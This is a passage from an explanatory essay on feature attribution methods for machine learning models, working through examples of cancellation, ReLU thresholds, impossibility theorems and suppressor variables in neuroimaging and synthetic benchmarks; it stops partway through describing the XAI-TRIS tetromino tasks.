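Lundstrom and colleagues use the model F = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The output is 0 at both points, and the straight line between them gives scores of (0, 0). A route through (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives (1, −1), because raising x₁ on the second leg lifts the output to 1 and lowering x₂ on the third brings it back to 0. For the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, a route that first circles the unit square n times gives (0.5 + n, 0.5 − n). With n = 100, the scores are 100.5 and −99.5, close to those of the two-sensor model, even though F contains no subtraction.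 All these scores satisfy the four axioms.

To rule them out, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls as inputs move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. They prove that a method satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy must be an average over paths on which no input reverses direction. The proof covers smooth models and, with a technical condition, many ReLU networks.

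Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both have the property, so a negative score from either one shows that the output decreases somewhere between the baseline and the input. The −100 in the two-sensor model is consistent with this, since raising sensor 2 lowers the output.

### A neuron at its threshold

Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley still agree when inputs interact through simple products such as x₁x₂, as Feng and colleagues prove. They can disagree over other interactions, including the kind that a ReLU creates. Take a single neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − kx₂), with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. As k passes 1, the opposing input becomes just strong enough to silence the neuron:

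| k | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | (1, −0.99) | (1, −0.99) | (0.505, −0.495) |
| 1.01 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum inside the neuron is t(1 − k), where t runs from 0 to 1. For t > 0, the sum is positive when k = 0.99, so the gradient is (1, −0.99), and negative when k = 1.01, so the gradient is zero. When k = 1, the whole line lies on the kink of the ReLU, where the gradient is undefined. Lerma and Lucas point out the same difficulty for the function max(x, y) on the line x = y.

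Shapley values need no gradients. They use the output with neither input, with x₁ alone, with x₂ alone and with both. For k = 0.99, these outputs are 0, 1, 0 and 0.01. For k = 1.01, only the last one changes, to 0, so each score changes by 0.005.

Completeness permits both answers because it fixes only the sum of the scores. The sum has to fall from 0.01 to 0, and any pair of the form (c, −c) meets that requirement, including (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5). With n inputs, completeness imposes one equation on n scores. That equation constrains the scores considerably when the output is large compared with them, but hardly at all when the output is a small remainder of larger terms that cancel.

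Lundstrom and colleagues prove a related result for changes in the input. For the function |y₁ − y₂| with y₁ = 1, moving y₂ from just below 1 to just above it changes the Integrated Gradients score for y₁ from 1 to −1, even though the output can be the same tiny number before and after. They also prove that such jumps cannot happen if the function's gradient changes at a limited rate.

The kink is the cause in the single neuron. Replacing the ReLU with the smooth function ln(1 + e¹⁰ᶻ)/10 changes the Integrated Gradients scores to about (0.51, −0.51) for k = 0.99 and (0.49, −0.49) for k = 1.01.

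Neither method clearly describes the neuron better. With k = 1.01, setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 0 to 1, so an Integrated Gradients score of zero misses a strong influence. The Shapley score of −0.5 reflects that influence but is half the size of the ablation effect, because it averages the effect of adding x₂ after x₁, when it cancels x₁, with the effect of adding it first, when it has nothing to cancel. But if both inputs grow together from zero, the neuron never responds, and scores of zero describe that correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement over min(x₁, x₂) and call the choice "somewhat subjective".

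One further axiom, Sundararajan and Najmi's demand monotonicity, does favour Shapley values here. It requires that if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it should not lower that input's score. By symmetry, if raising an input never raises the output, raising it should not raise its score. Integrated Gradients violates this second condition. With k fixed at 1, increasing x₂ from 0.99 to 1.01 strengthens the opposing evidence, yet the Integrated Gradients score for x₂ rises from −0.99 to 0. Its Shapley score falls from −0.495 to −0.5.

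It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Feng and colleagues trained ReLU networks on simulated data, computed both kinds of score for 100 randomly chosen inputs and judged the differences "not excessively big". But random inputs rarely fall where opposing terms almost balance, so the result provides little evidence about those cases. Reporting positive and negative parts separately is another way to keep the lost information.

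### Two ways to write one function

Cancellation can also happen entirely inside a network. The networks F(x) = x and G(x) = 101x − 100x give the same output for every x, but G has two hidden units that each copy x and a read-out with weights 101 and −100. Implementation invariance requires the input to get the same score in both networks. Because there is only one input, completeness alone requires that score to be 1 when x = 1 and the baseline is zero.

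F tolerates errors in its weights better than G does. If each weight can be off by one per cent, F's output stays between 0.99 and 1.01, while G's, like the two-sensor model's, can be anywhere from −1.01 to 3.01. Someone who plans to round the weights to save memory needs to know this, but no input score that obeys the axiom can show it.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the axiom by noting that training can reach different weights for the same function by accident, and that explanations should not depend on such accidents. That is a good reason when explaining what the function does with its inputs, but differences in weights matter when assessing how safely a particular network computes the function.

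Methods that break the axiom do not necessarily help. DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, divides up the change from a baseline layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues compare its scores for two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g compute the same function, because both output zero whenever x₁ is below 1. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, so the cancellation ratio from its scores is 2 for f and 3 for g. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's scores depend on the wiring, but for the network 101x − 100x it adds the two branches and gives 1, like the other methods.

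*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT among the methods that break implementation invariance. The ε variant of LRP is an exception in ReLU networks. Ancona and colleagues proved that it equals gradient times input in these networks, so it depends only on the function. It gives (3, −1) for both f and g. Those scores add up to 2 instead of 1 because the remaining −1 goes to the constant −1 inside each network.

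Seeing the cancellation inside G requires scoring its hidden units. Lundstrom and colleagues describe conductance, a version of Integrated Gradients that measures how much of the change in output passes through each neuron. For G at x = 1, conductance gives scores of 101 and −100, and the cancellation ratio is 201.

These scores depend on how the network is written. Suppose the hidden units instead compute p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, where h₁ and h₂ are the two copies of x. The read-out 0.71p + 142q gives the same output as before. Since the copies are equal, q is always zero, so the contributions are 1 and 0 and the cancellation ratio drops to 1.

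The danger remains, because an error of 0.01 in q still moves the output by 1.42. The white noise gain does reflect this. It is about 0.00005 in both versions because the change of units is a rotation, which preserves the length of the weight vector and the response to x.

In a real transformer, the attention heads and layers are separate parts of the computation, so the list of components is less arbitrary than in this example. Ranking components by score can also work in practice. Lundstrom and colleagues set neurons in the image classifier ResNet-152 to zero in order of their average conductance over the training images. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring neurons first reduced accuracy much faster than removing neurons at random. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference, which they attributed to importance being spread evenly.

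### What complete and linear methods cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for rich classes of models, complete and linear attribution methods cannot reliably show what happens when one input changes a little. For these models, a rejected loan applicant could not rely on such a method to find out whether a higher income would raise the model's output, and a hospital could not rely on one to find out whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

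In their set-up, the user chooses one input of one example, a window around that input's value, and two possible behaviours inside the window, such as rising and falling. The user sees all the scores for the example and guesses which behaviour the model has. There are two assumptions:

- The baseline puts the chosen input outside the window with some positive probability. A baseline of zeros does so unless the input's actual value is close to zero.
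- The class of possible models includes functions that follow either behaviour inside the window and consist of two straight pieces outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks qualify.

Linearity here means only that, if a model adds up functions of single inputs, each input's score depends on its own function alone.

Specificity here is the lowest probability of a correct guess over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest over all models with the second behaviour. Under the theorem, their sum is at most 1 for any complete and linear method and any rule for guessing from its scores. A user who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would get a sum of exactly 1.

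The proof builds models that depend on one input. By completeness, that input's score is the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. Keeping the function fixed inside the window around x and changing its slope outside can shift the baseline average enough to produce any chosen score. Any local behaviour is therefore compatible with any score.

Three functions show how this works for x = 2 and a baseline of zero. The line x/2 rises steadily to 1. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) reaches 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. A third function climbs to 1.5 at x = 1 and falls back to 1 at x = 2. In all three cases x gets a score of 1, although near x = 2 the first function is rising, the second is flat and the third is falling.

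The result holds without cancellation. The examples have only one input, so no inputs oppose each other, and the first two functions never decrease. The two-sensor model has a cancellation ratio of 201, but the theorem does not apply to it if the user knows that the model is linear. The user can then divide each score by the input's distance from the baseline to recover the exact weight, and use the weights to calculate the effect of any change. An auditor can therefore face either problem alone or both together.

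Bilodeau and colleagues offer evidence against the objection that the theorem describes only the worst case and that trained networks may be better behaved than the functions in the proof. For a simple family of models, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with that of the slope at x = 1 between a quarter and half of the time.

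They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and used the scores to predict what happens when an input moves by up to ten per cent of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the most widely used implementation of Shapley values, performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two related local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was near chance. The experiments used small networks and only two tasks, so they do not settle how larger models behave, but they suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

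There are several ways out:

- For sufficiently small changes, the gradient gives the right answer, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for the question of whether the output is sensitive to an input.
- Restricting the models helps if the restriction is severe enough. Linear models escape the theorem, but limiting how steep the functions may be is not enough.
- Moving the baseline inside the window removes the first assumption. For a model with one input, the score then becomes a direct comparison of two nearby outputs.
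- The user can query the model itself. To detect whether changing ten pixels by five per cent moves the output by more than one per cent, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 evaluations for over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms, if the output cannot change faster than the inputs. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The theorem covers the interventional form of SHAP but not the observational form, for which Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result but have not proved one. It also does not cover computing scores for many inputs or baselines, which amounts to querying the model.

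A defender of the axioms could also say that complete scores explain how the output came to differ from its baseline value, which is a different question. For the three functions above, a score of 1 is the correct answer to that question. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the task before choosing a method. But people often use scores to answer the other question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

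| Axiom or inference | Does it hold under cancellation? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes, but it does not limit the size of opposing scores | Example by Lundstrom and colleagues |
| Linearity | Yes; with completeness and dummy it forces 101 and −100 | Derivation from the axioms |
| Sensitivity | Yes, but it covers only inputs that change alone, so a silenced neuron can still give zeros | ReLU calculation |
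| Dummy | Yes for Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley; observational Shapley values can break it even without cancellation | Example by Sundararajan and Najmi |
| Symmetry | Yes, but it seldom applies to opposing inputs, because swapping them changes the output | Definition |
| Implementation invariance | Yes, and it hides cancellation inside the network | Comparison of x with 101x − 100x |
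| The inputs with the largest scores roughly reproduce the output | No | Two- and three-input examples |
| Resetting one input to its baseline changes the output by its score | Yes in linear models; not in general | Two-sensor and ReLU calculations |
| A tiny change in the model changes the scores only slightly | Yes for Baseline Shapley if the output varies continuously; no for Integrated Gradients at a ReLU threshold | ReLU calculation |
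| A score of zero means that the output ignores the input | No, with or without cancellation | ReLU calculation; theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues |
| A positive score means that raising the input raises the output | Yes in linear models if the input is above its baseline; not in general, with or without cancellation | Theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues |
| Modest input scores mean that the network tolerates small internal errors | No | Comparison of x with 101x − 100x |

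## What each method reports for an input that only removes noise

Sensor 2 in the two-sensor model is a suppressor variable, meaning that it is unrelated to the signal but helps the model recover it. Statisticians have discussed such variables since at least 1941 (Horst and co-authors). Darlington (1968) and Conger (1974) each proposed a definition, but Martin and Haufe (2026) note in *cc-Shapley* that the definitions partly contradict each other and sometimes make sense only for linear models. Their own causal definition also includes inputs that are related to the target. Inputs with no relation to the target make the cleanest test of an attribution method, because nobody disputes that they are uninformative on their own.

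Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated. But with their figures (15 per cent of patients have diabetes and the noise has a standard deviation of 10), a reading of 135 implies a 66 per cent chance of diabetes after an average breakfast of C = 60 and a 0.3 per cent chance after one of C = 100. The larger breakfast accounts for the high reading by itself. A good model therefore gives C a negative weight, and observational Shapley values give large breakfasts a negative score. Someone who took that score at face value would conclude that a big breakfast makes diabetes less likely.

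### A weight of 2 on a channel without signal

Neuroscientists often train a classifier on brain recordings to distinguish two experimental conditions, then use its weights to infer which parts of the brain were involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) that this inference can be badly wrong. In their extreme example, a surgeon who uses the weights to decide where to cut removes the wrong tissue and leaves in place the tissue that should have been removed.

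They illustrate the problem with two recording channels. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other. Channel 2 averages zero in both, so it carries no information about the condition. Within each condition the noise follows a normal distribution with covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The best classifier for such data, linear discriminant analysis, has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the two averages. That difference is (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 0.063 and the first column of Σ⁻¹ is (0.15, 0.30)/0.063, so the weights are proportional to (1, 2), with the channel without signal getting twice the weight of the channel with signal.

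When channel 2 rises by 1, the noise in channel 1 falls by 2 on average (−0.30/0.15), so adding twice channel 2 removes the noise the two channels share. This lowers the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and raises the correlation between the output and the condition from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92.

Both weights are positive here, so they give no indication of a subtraction. The cancellation ratio can also fail to reveal it. Take a recording from the first condition with noise of −1 in channel 1 and 0.5 in channel 2. The readings are 0.5 and 0.5, their contributions are 0.5 and 1, and the ratio is 1, the lowest possible value. With the signs of the noise reversed, the readings are 2.5 and −0.5, the contributions are 2.5 and −1, and the ratio is 2.3. The classifier removes noise in both cases, but the contributions have opposite signs only in the second.

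A suppressor can be an earlier measurement rather than a separate sensor. Haufe and colleagues also describe a classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus from activity before and after it. Because the classifier relies on the change in activity, it may put a large weight on the activity before the stimulus, which cannot contain any response.

### From weights to an activation pattern

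Haufe and colleagues distinguish backward models from forward models. A backward model estimates the signal from the data, ŝ = wᵀx. A forward model describes how the signal produces the data, x = aŝ + ε, where ε is the part of the data the signal doesn't explain. The surgeon needs the activation pattern a, whose entries show how strongly the signal appears in each channel.

Every linear backward model has exactly one matching forward model if ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. With Σₓ as the covariance matrix of the data, the pattern for a single output is

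a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

For optimal weights, this is the identity that links an array's weights to its steering vector. In the example, the variation between conditions adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the first entry of Σ, so the first entry of Σₓ is 3.27. Multiplying Σₓ by the weights (1, 2) gives (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0). Dividing by the output's variance, which is also 2.67, gives a pattern of exactly (1, 0). Multiplying the noise covariance Σ by the same weights would give (0.42, 0), which points in the same direction.

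Haufe and colleagues also tested the conversion on real recordings of the brain's electrical activity at rest. According to physics, a single small source in the brain produces a smooth field across the scalp. For five extracted signals, the field of one such source had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the activation patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the weights. Some of the weights were largest over the centre of the head even though the signal came from the back. Nobody knows the true sources in these recordings, but the close match between the patterns and the field of a single source is good evidence that the patterns describe where the signals appear.

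As in a sensor array, any noise left in the output shows up in the pattern too. Forcing most weights to zero doesn't make the weights a reliable guide either, because a model with few nonzero weights can still use a suppressor.

If the weights come from ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the target. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that it then gives no more information than testing each channel separately. This is awkward for anyone who wants to explain a model, because they could compute the pattern from the training data without looking at the model.

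### The same suppressor under a dozen methods

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular methods report in a general version of this example. The target z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Input 1 is z plus noise with standard deviation s₁, input 2 is noise with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises are normally distributed with correlation c. The best classifier is linear, with weights

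w₁ = α and w₂ = −αk, where k = c s₁/s₂

and α = 1/√(1 + k²) scales the weight vector to length 1. The suppressor's weight is zero only when the noises are uncorrelated.

For s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, k is 1.012 and the weights are (0.703, −0.711), so the suppressor has the slightly larger weight in magnitude. Using both inputs, the classifier makes errors on 3 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for the best classifier that uses only input 1.

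The table shows each method's result for this classifier. Scores that depend on the case are for the input (2, 1), where z = 1, the noise in both inputs is 1, and the output is 0.69.

| Method | What it measures | Suppressor's score | Input 1 | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | −αk | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error when a weight becomes zero | α²c²s₁² | 1.02 | 0.25 |
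| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error after shuffling the input's values between cases | 2α²c²s₁² | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Partial dependence | Average output with this input fixed and the other drawn independently | −αkx₂ | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Interventional Shapley | Contribution relative to an average input | −αkx₂ | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Contribution relative to zero | −αkx₂ | 1.41 | −0.71 |
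| Observational Shapley | As above, but unknown inputs follow the known ones | ½α(c²h − kx₂) | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change that brings the output to the decision threshold | αk × output | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| Shapley shares of R², retrained models | Share of explained variance | Half the gain in R² from adding the input | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Shapley shares of R², one model | The same, using only the full model's weights | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
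| Activation pattern | Covariance of input and output | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Marginal plot | Average output among cases with this value of the input | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| FIRM | Spread of those averages over all values | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |

In the observational formula, h = x₁ − tanh(x₁/s₁²) is the expected noise in input 1 given its value. LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for many random variations of an input, gives scores approximately proportional to the gradient. Basic layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients here.

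Some of Wilming and colleagues' formulas differ from those in the table. Their expression for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, although the score for a linear model is the weight times the input's distance from the baseline. Their counterfactual does not lie on the decision threshold. They also report a negative share of R² for the suppressor after retraining, because they fix the length of the weight vectors. The share is positive with the actual R² values, which are 0.56 for input 1 alone and 0.78 for both inputs. These differences do not change which methods give the suppressor a non-zero score.

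Shuffling the suppressor does exactly twice the damage of deleting it. Deletion leaves the noise in input 1 uncancelled, while shuffling also adds the same amount of unrelated noise from another case. Researchers often use both procedures to test explanations, and by that standard an explanation that assigns zero to the suppressor is incomplete.

A more practical flaw is that the counterfactual changes the suppressor (input 2) slightly more than the informative input, even though changing the suppressor could not affect the target. The combined change would still alter the classifier's decision.

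### What a score of exactly zero requires

Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the use of training-data statistics, including correlations between inputs. That can't be the whole explanation, because observational Shapley values also use those correlations but give −0.13.

The methods that report zero all relate one input at a time to the output or the target. The activation pattern needs the covariance matrix, marginal plots and FIRM need the average output for each value of an input, and the R² version needs each input's correlation with the target. The suppressor alone gives no information about the best classifier's output, because that classifier removes it completely from the output. The average of input 1 given x₂ is kx₂, so the average output given x₂ is α(kx₂ − kx₂) = 0.

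Shapley values also measure what an input adds once the others are known. When input 1 reads 2, the expected reading on input 2, the suppressor, is 0.64. The actual reading is 1, which suggests that more of input 1 is noise than expected, so the output goes down. The suppressor's score is half of that reduction. Martin and Haufe call the same effect collider bias, where two unrelated causes become related once we know their common effect.

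The zeros also depend on the model being optimal. If training had left the suppressor with only half its best weight, its entry in the activation pattern would be 16 per cent of input 1's.

Looking at inputs one at a time has a serious limitation, because it can miss inputs that are informative only in combination. For example, if the target is the product of two fair coin tosses, each recorded as 1 or −1, neither coin alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it. The activation pattern, marginal plots and FIRM would all give both coins a score of zero. Martin and Haufe use a similar product to argue that single-input measures are not enough, although their version records the coins as 0 and 1, so each coin carries some information by itself.

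The proposed remedy still takes the other inputs into account, but treats their values as set by an experimenter instead of observed. If someone sets the glucose reading to 135 by hand, the reading is no longer evidence about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. This requires a causal diagram of the data, which an auditor of a model with thousands of inputs will rarely have.

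### Patterns inside a ReLU network

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, extend activation patterns to deep networks. Using the two-sensor model, they observe that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. If the distractor appeared twice as strongly in sensor 2, the weights would have to turn from (1, −1) to (1, −0.5). If half of the signal also reached sensor 2, the weights would keep their direction and grow to (2, −2). The weights therefore show more about what a neuron ignores than about what it detects.

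PatternAttribution splits each neuron's input into a signal part and a distractor part. The signal part is the neuron's activation pattern times its output. For the readings (101, 100), the pattern is (1, 0) and the output is 1, so the signal part is (1, 0) and the distractor part is (100, 100). PatternAttribution then multiplies the signal part by the weights, which gives the first reading a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.

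Those scores add up to the output, and an input with zero weight would score zero, so PatternAttribution satisfies completeness and dummy. With a baseline of zeros, adding linearity would force scores of 101 and −100, so the method must violate linearity. It gives sensor 1 a score of 101 in the model x₁ and sensor 2 a score of 100 in the model x₂. Linearity would then require scores of (101, −100) for x₁ − x₂, but the method gives (1, 0). In effect, it uses the distractor part of each input as the baseline, which it estimates separately for each input.

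A ReLU complicates matters because it blocks negative sums. The weights then need to cancel the distractor only for inputs that activate the neuron, and the distractor may differ between active and inactive cases. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate separate patterns for the two. For positive sums the pattern is

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[xy] − wᵀE₊[x]E[y])

Here y = wᵀx is the sum before the ReLU, E₊ is the average over inputs with positive y, and E is the average over all inputs. The denominator ensures that wᵀa₊ = 1.

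Both techniques then work backwards from the output, layer by layer, as in a gradient computation. PatternNet replaces each neuron's weights with a₊ and produces an estimate of the signal in the input. PatternAttribution replaces each weight wᵢ with wᵢa₊ᵢ and produces scores. Because these products add up to 1, each active neuron's score passes to its inputs in full.

The approach rests on several assumptions:

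- Training has worked well enough for each neuron to cancel its distractor.
- Among active cases, and separately among inactive ones, the signal part is proportional to the neuron's output.
- Constant terms (biases) contribute nothing.
- One can treat each neuron separately and combine the results.

The last assumption can fail even in a tiny network. Suppose one hidden neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another copies x₂, and the output is the first minus twice the second, which is still x₁ − x₂. Assume that the readings are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and that the signal has power 1 and the distractor power 100. At the output, PatternNet and PatternAttribution both correctly give all the credit to the first hidden neuron. But that neuron computes s + 2d, which is nearly all distractor, and its pattern is (0.501, 0.499). Both methods therefore give almost half the credit to sensor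 2, which contains none of the signal and would get exactly zero if the network were a single linear layer.

Kindermans and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, an image classifier. For each neuron, they measured how well the supposed distractor part could predict the neuron's output, which it should not be able to do. Signal estimates based on the weights did little better than random directions in the higher layers, whereas the learned patterns did much better on images not used to fit them. This suggests that neurons in VGG-16 do a good deal of cancelling. It is weaker evidence that the final scores are right, since the patterns were fitted to minimise the same kind of leftover correlation and each neuron was tested separately.

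A second test, on the whole network, blanked out patches of an image in order of their scores and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. PatternAttribution with separate patterns for active and inactive cases did best by a large margin, but a version with a single pattern per neuron did worse than multiplying gradient and input. A method does well on this kind of test by finding whatever the model depends on, including suppressors, so the test can't confirm that the method correctly ignores them. Gjølbye and colleagues later adapted activation patterns to explanations of individual predictions by non-linear models.

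### Is a score on a suppressor a false positive?

Wilming and colleagues propose that an input can count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. Under this definition, a method that gives a suppressor any importance produces a false positive. Haufe and colleagues (2026) call the corresponding requirement for methods the statistical association property and argue that the usual purposes of explanations depend on it. For example, a scientist looking for genes related to a disease doesn't want a method to highlight unrelated ones. A doctor who sees that a model relies on something irrelevant to the diagnosis may reject the model even though it works perfectly. Wilming and colleagues also worry that experts may take a highlighted suppressor as evidence of a medical connection that doesn't exist.

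Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, instead separate the properties of a real object from the numbers fed into the program. The numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To measure the effect of one number, they change it and leave the others as they were, which leads to interventional Shapley values. In a linear model, a suppressor with a non-zero weight gets a non-zero score whenever its value differs from the average, and on this view the score is correct.

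In experiments by Janzing and colleagues, interventional values come much closer to the right answer than observational ones. But they define the right answer as the weight times the distance from the average, which already assumes their view. Their position therefore depends on the argument about causes, which seems sound for questions about the program. If an engineer deleted the suppressor from the classifier above because it had scored zero, the error rate would rise from 3 to at least 13 per cent.

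Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, get more out of the disagreement by using both answers. They ask whether a brain measurement is related to the experimental condition by itself, and whether it still helps to identify the condition when all the other measurements are known. For experiments in which a stimulus comes first and the brain responds, the combinations mean the following:

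| Related by itself | Helps given the others | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus, direct or indirect |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect only |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither |

Suppressors fall in the third row. Other researchers had called them confounds, a term Weichwald and colleagues reject. They describe the ability to find suppressors as "a useful feature" of models that decode brain activity. A measurement in this row must influence one of the other measurements or share a cause with it. If researchers also assume that no relevant cause is missing from the data, they can even use this to infer which brain rhythm influences which.

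The rules assume that causes never offset each other or combine in a way that testing them one at a time would miss. The two coins violate this assumption. The rules would put both coins in the third row, although together they fully determine the target.

Weichwald and colleagues also point out that when brain activity comes before the event, as when a model predicts a hand movement, a region in the activation pattern might cause the movement or might only share a cause with it. The surgeon who switched from weights to patterns could therefore still cut in the wrong place.

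The hardest case for an auditor is an input that looks like a learned shortcut. Image classifiers sometimes learn to recognise a watermark that happens to accompany one class in the training data. *Feature salience* (2026), a study of what drives explanations, notes that a watermark can also be a pure suppressor, and that it may then get a high score without any shortcut learning. Attribution scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases, according to the study, yet they call for different responses. A classifier that relies on the shortcut is likely to fail on images without the watermark, but one that only subtracts the watermark's influence may do just as well on them, because there is nothing to subtract. An auditor could separate these two pure cases without the model by checking whether the watermark is associated with the class in the training data.

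### How often suppressors mislead in practice

A small study suggests that the danger may be less common than the examples imply. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) took recordings from electrodes inside one resting patient's skull, divided them into trials of two made-up conditions, and added an artificial response to one condition. They varied the strength of the response and the number of electrodes that received it, from 2 to all 38. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier and checked whether electrodes without the added response ranked highly.

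Such false positives appeared only when the response was weak, and they rarely reached the top ten. Testing each electrode separately, which many researchers treat as the ground truth, also produced false positives, but when the response was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that the weights sometimes indicate the signal reliably.

The result is reassuring for strong signals, but the Gaussian example does not explain it, because making the signal stronger there leaves the ratio between the two best weights unchanged. The classifiers in the study, however, favour small weights, so adding weight to remove noise brings little benefit once the signal alone separates the conditions. Models trained without this preference might behave differently. With only 116 trials, some of the false positives at weak signals may also have come from chance errors in the weights rather than suppression.

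The study also kept the patient's natural noise throughout and did not vary the correlation between the electrodes' noise. This correlation creates suppressors. In the Gaussian example, lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.1 shrinks the suppressor's weight to an eighth of the informative input's. Ignoring the suppressor would then raise the error rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

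## Benchmarks in which the right answer is known

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda added a known response to real recordings. Other researchers generate all of the data, including the noise, so they can choose how strongly the noise correlates between inputs, and therefore how much a model gains by cancelling it. They also have to decide what the right attribution score is. Some benchmarks give a method credit for scoring inputs that carry information about the target, and others for scoring inputs that the network uses, so a method can do well on one benchmark and badly on another.

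### Small images with a planted distractor

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, enlarged the two-sensor model to images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image is

x = λ₁ a y + λ₂ d ρ + λ₃ η

where y is the class (1 or −1), ρ is the random strength of a distractor and η is noise that correlates across pixels. The signal pattern a has blobs in the upper left and lower left corners. The distractor pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right corners. The upper left corner therefore contains both, and the upper right corner contains only the distractor. A pixel counts as important if a is non-zero there.

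The experiment used logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. At the highest strength, where λ₁ is 0.08 and the other two factors are 0.46, accuracy was almost perfect. The main metric, AUROC, is the probability that a random important pixel has a larger absolute score than a random unimportant one, so guessing gives 0.5. A second metric, which uses only the highest scores because a model may reasonably use just some of the important pixels, gave a similar ranking.

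At the highest signal strength, activation patterns, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to an AUROC of 1. LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off near 0.6. Layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP fell in between, even though SHAP was set to account for correlations between inputs. SHAP's result fits the formulas in the previous section, where observational Shapley values reduce a suppressor's score, but not to zero.

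Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation scored the corner with only the distractor higher than the corner with only the signal, probably because both scores grow with the size of the reading as well as the weight, and the distractor's factor is almost six times the signal's. The plain gradient, which ignores the size of the reading, ranked just behind PatternNet and PatternAttribution on single images.

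The definition of importance in this benchmark largely determines which method scores best. The important pixels are exactly those that covary with the class, and an activation pattern estimates this covariance from the model's output. Its success shows that the estimate works with 800 training images, but with a good linear classifier, any other method was very unlikely to score best.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution also have a weakness that the metrics don't capture. Their maps for a single image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suspect that statistics of the whole training set dominate these maps, in which case the maps reveal little about an individual decision.

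In a harder version of the experiment, the signal appeared only in the upper left corner, where the distractor covered it. The classifier then had to rely more on the upper right corner to remove the distractor, and the methods that had assigned importance to suppressors assigned them even more.

### Tetrominoes on three backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to non-linear problems. They generated 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels for each combination of task and background. The images contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, and there are four tasks:

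- Linear: a T near the upper left corner or an L near the lower right.
- Multiplicative: the same shapes in the same places, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
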